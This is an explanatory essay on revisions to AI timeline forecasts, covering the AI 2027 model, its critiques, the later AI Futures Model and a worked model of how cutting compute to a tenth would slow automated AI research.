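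titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied past AI systems had slowed research down. This came from a programming error, and correcting it alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, the median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500. They also apologised for a widely shared chart whose curve hadn't come from the model, though they pointed out that it predicted longer horizons for 2025 than the model did.

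*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside assessment, argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The forecasters made a similar point, and said a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. That is a reasonable defence of modelling, but when correcting a model moves its median forecast by more than two years, its dates deserve much less confidence than its account of what drives progress.

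### How the later model treats compute

The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), simulates slower growth in compute and staff, which slows capability growth, together with AI's contribution to research, which speeds it up. The model also keeps a version of the disputed horizon curve, in which each doubling of the horizon is usually somewhat easier than the last.

With typical settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did with its accelerating curve. The forecasters divided the delay among four changes:

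| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly about the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute counted as a research input | 1 year |

The last two rows account for two of the five years, so how compute and staff were treated mattered about as much as how automation was treated. Part of the second row came from fixing a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI doubled research output, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, even though new ideas get harder to find.

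The choice of horizon curve still made a big difference. With Kokotajlo's settings, the accelerating curve gave 2029 for an "Automated Coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A plain exponential gave 2034, or 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months, so the curve's shape could matter less if the recent pace continued.

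Once AI can do all the coding, the model focuses on AI's research taste. In the typical case, improvements in taste alone couldn't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of AI's uplift took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter. The model also adds new chips over time, which helps progress continue when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. A compute slowdown would delay superintelligence most in the simulations where the acceleration fizzled out, because AI needed more compute to reach superintelligence in those cases.

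The expected slowdown also pushes the late end of the forecast further out. In December 2025, Lifland put a 10% chance on automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that compute and human labour grow more slowly the further ahead the model looks. If AI hasn't automated coding before growth slows, each further step takes longer, so a modest shortfall in capability can delay automation by many years.

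### Revised dates

The forecasts have moved in both directions since 2025. The milestones in the table differ, and every date is a median except the last, which is when the forecasters think the milestone will probably arrive.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's horizon model, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
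| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The April 2026 date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to push those dates back, before allowing for any help from AI.

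In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying on the time horizon alone. They added two measures, the leading company's revenue and the uplift that AI gives programmers, and gave uplift the most weight. They acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and that people disagree strongly about how far the curve should bend. In doing so, they accepted much of titotal's main objection.

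The uplift method, which needs no infinite horizon, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Kokotajlo thought that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Starting from an uplift of 2, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. All three methods produced similar dates. The AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging but admitted that the forecasters might have chosen their estimates to fit what they already believed.

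METR's assessment of Anthropic then led the whole group to move its forecasts to 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The original date may therefore be roughly right even though the model that produced it was wrong, because AI sped up research much sooner than either model predicted.

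The new dates also change the order of events. If AI had taken until 2032 to automate coding, compute growth would probably have slowed first, while people were still doing most of the research. If AI automates coding in 2027, the slowdown comes at about the same time or later. The AI workforce would then start with a large stock of chips, and the gains of the first few years would matter more than the long-run growth rate.

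Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. AI might become superhuman at that work and still lack the data to master other fields. Tadepalli also argues that experimental compute drove much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, a chip shortage would slow the trend that changed the forecasts.

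### Cutting compute to a tenth

A gradual slowdown soon adds up to a large shortfall. If a company's compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, after two years and four months it has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. A government trying to slow AI development could produce the same shortfall at once by restricting chips. How much would having a tenth of the compute slow automated research?

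Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by training compute gives a poor estimate of how much a compute cut slows progress. Dividing the company's total past training compute by ten exaggerates the slowdown, because the company's best model then comes out as less capable overnight, though the company still has it. Keeping the past total and shrinking only new training understates the slowdown, because each new algorithm then counts as if it had also improved all the training done years ago.

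The August version of the AI Futures Model avoids both errors by simulating the training run itself. An improved algorithm raises the value of future training only. If X is the effective compute that has gone into the best model so far, and c is the number of training operations a year, then:

dX/dt = A × c

Dividing by X gives X's growth rate, A × c ÷ X. Cutting c to a tenth immediately cuts this growth rate to a tenth. After that, A keeps rising while X barely grows, so X's growth rate recovers until X grows as fast as A. The recovery is incomplete because the cut also reduces compute for experiments and AI researchers, which slows the growth of A.

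For example, suppose that A and X have both been growing tenfold a year on a fixed stock of chips, and that the cut slows A's growth to twofold a year. Effective compute at first grows only 1.3-fold a year. If A keeps doubling each year, the annual growth of effective compute rises to 1.4-fold after one year and 1.6-fold after two, and gradually approaches twofold. In reality, A's growth would also change, because ideas get harder to find.

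To include that, compare the two companies when their best models are equally capable. Call the eventual slowdown N, and let R be the factor by which the cut would slow algorithmic progress if both companies had equally good algorithms. The company with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and its A turns out to be 10/N times as high. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, which slows it by a further factor of (10/N)^β:

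N = R × (10/N)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = (R × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If R is 3.2 and β is 1, N is 5.7, meaning progress is 5.7 times slower. If ideas don't get harder to find, β is zero and N equals R, or 3.2. If they get harder extremely quickly, N approaches 10, because better algorithms do almost nothing to make up for the missing chips.

In simulations with the modified model, a company whose compute drops to a tenth of the current level and stays there typically takes about six years to make the progress that a company with compute fixed at the current level makes in one. The 80% interval for this slowdown factor is 3.5 to 8. The factor depends little on when the cut comes. With typical settings, it ranges from 5.2 to 6 across different levels of capability, and it is about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI automates coding.

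Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. The model's estimate of how much experimental compute matters is also uncertain, because it comes from asking AI researchers. The model gives experiments almost all the weight once AI has automated research, so it largely assumes that extra AI labour can't replace them. If labour could replace experiments more easily, R and the slowdown would both be smaller.

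The model also treats all training as one continuous run, which probably makes the estimated slowdown too small. Real developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, for instance to use a new design, and that would take far longer on a tenth of the compute. Another simplification pushes the estimate up. The simulations cut compute for final training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion, while a real company could protect whichever it needed most.
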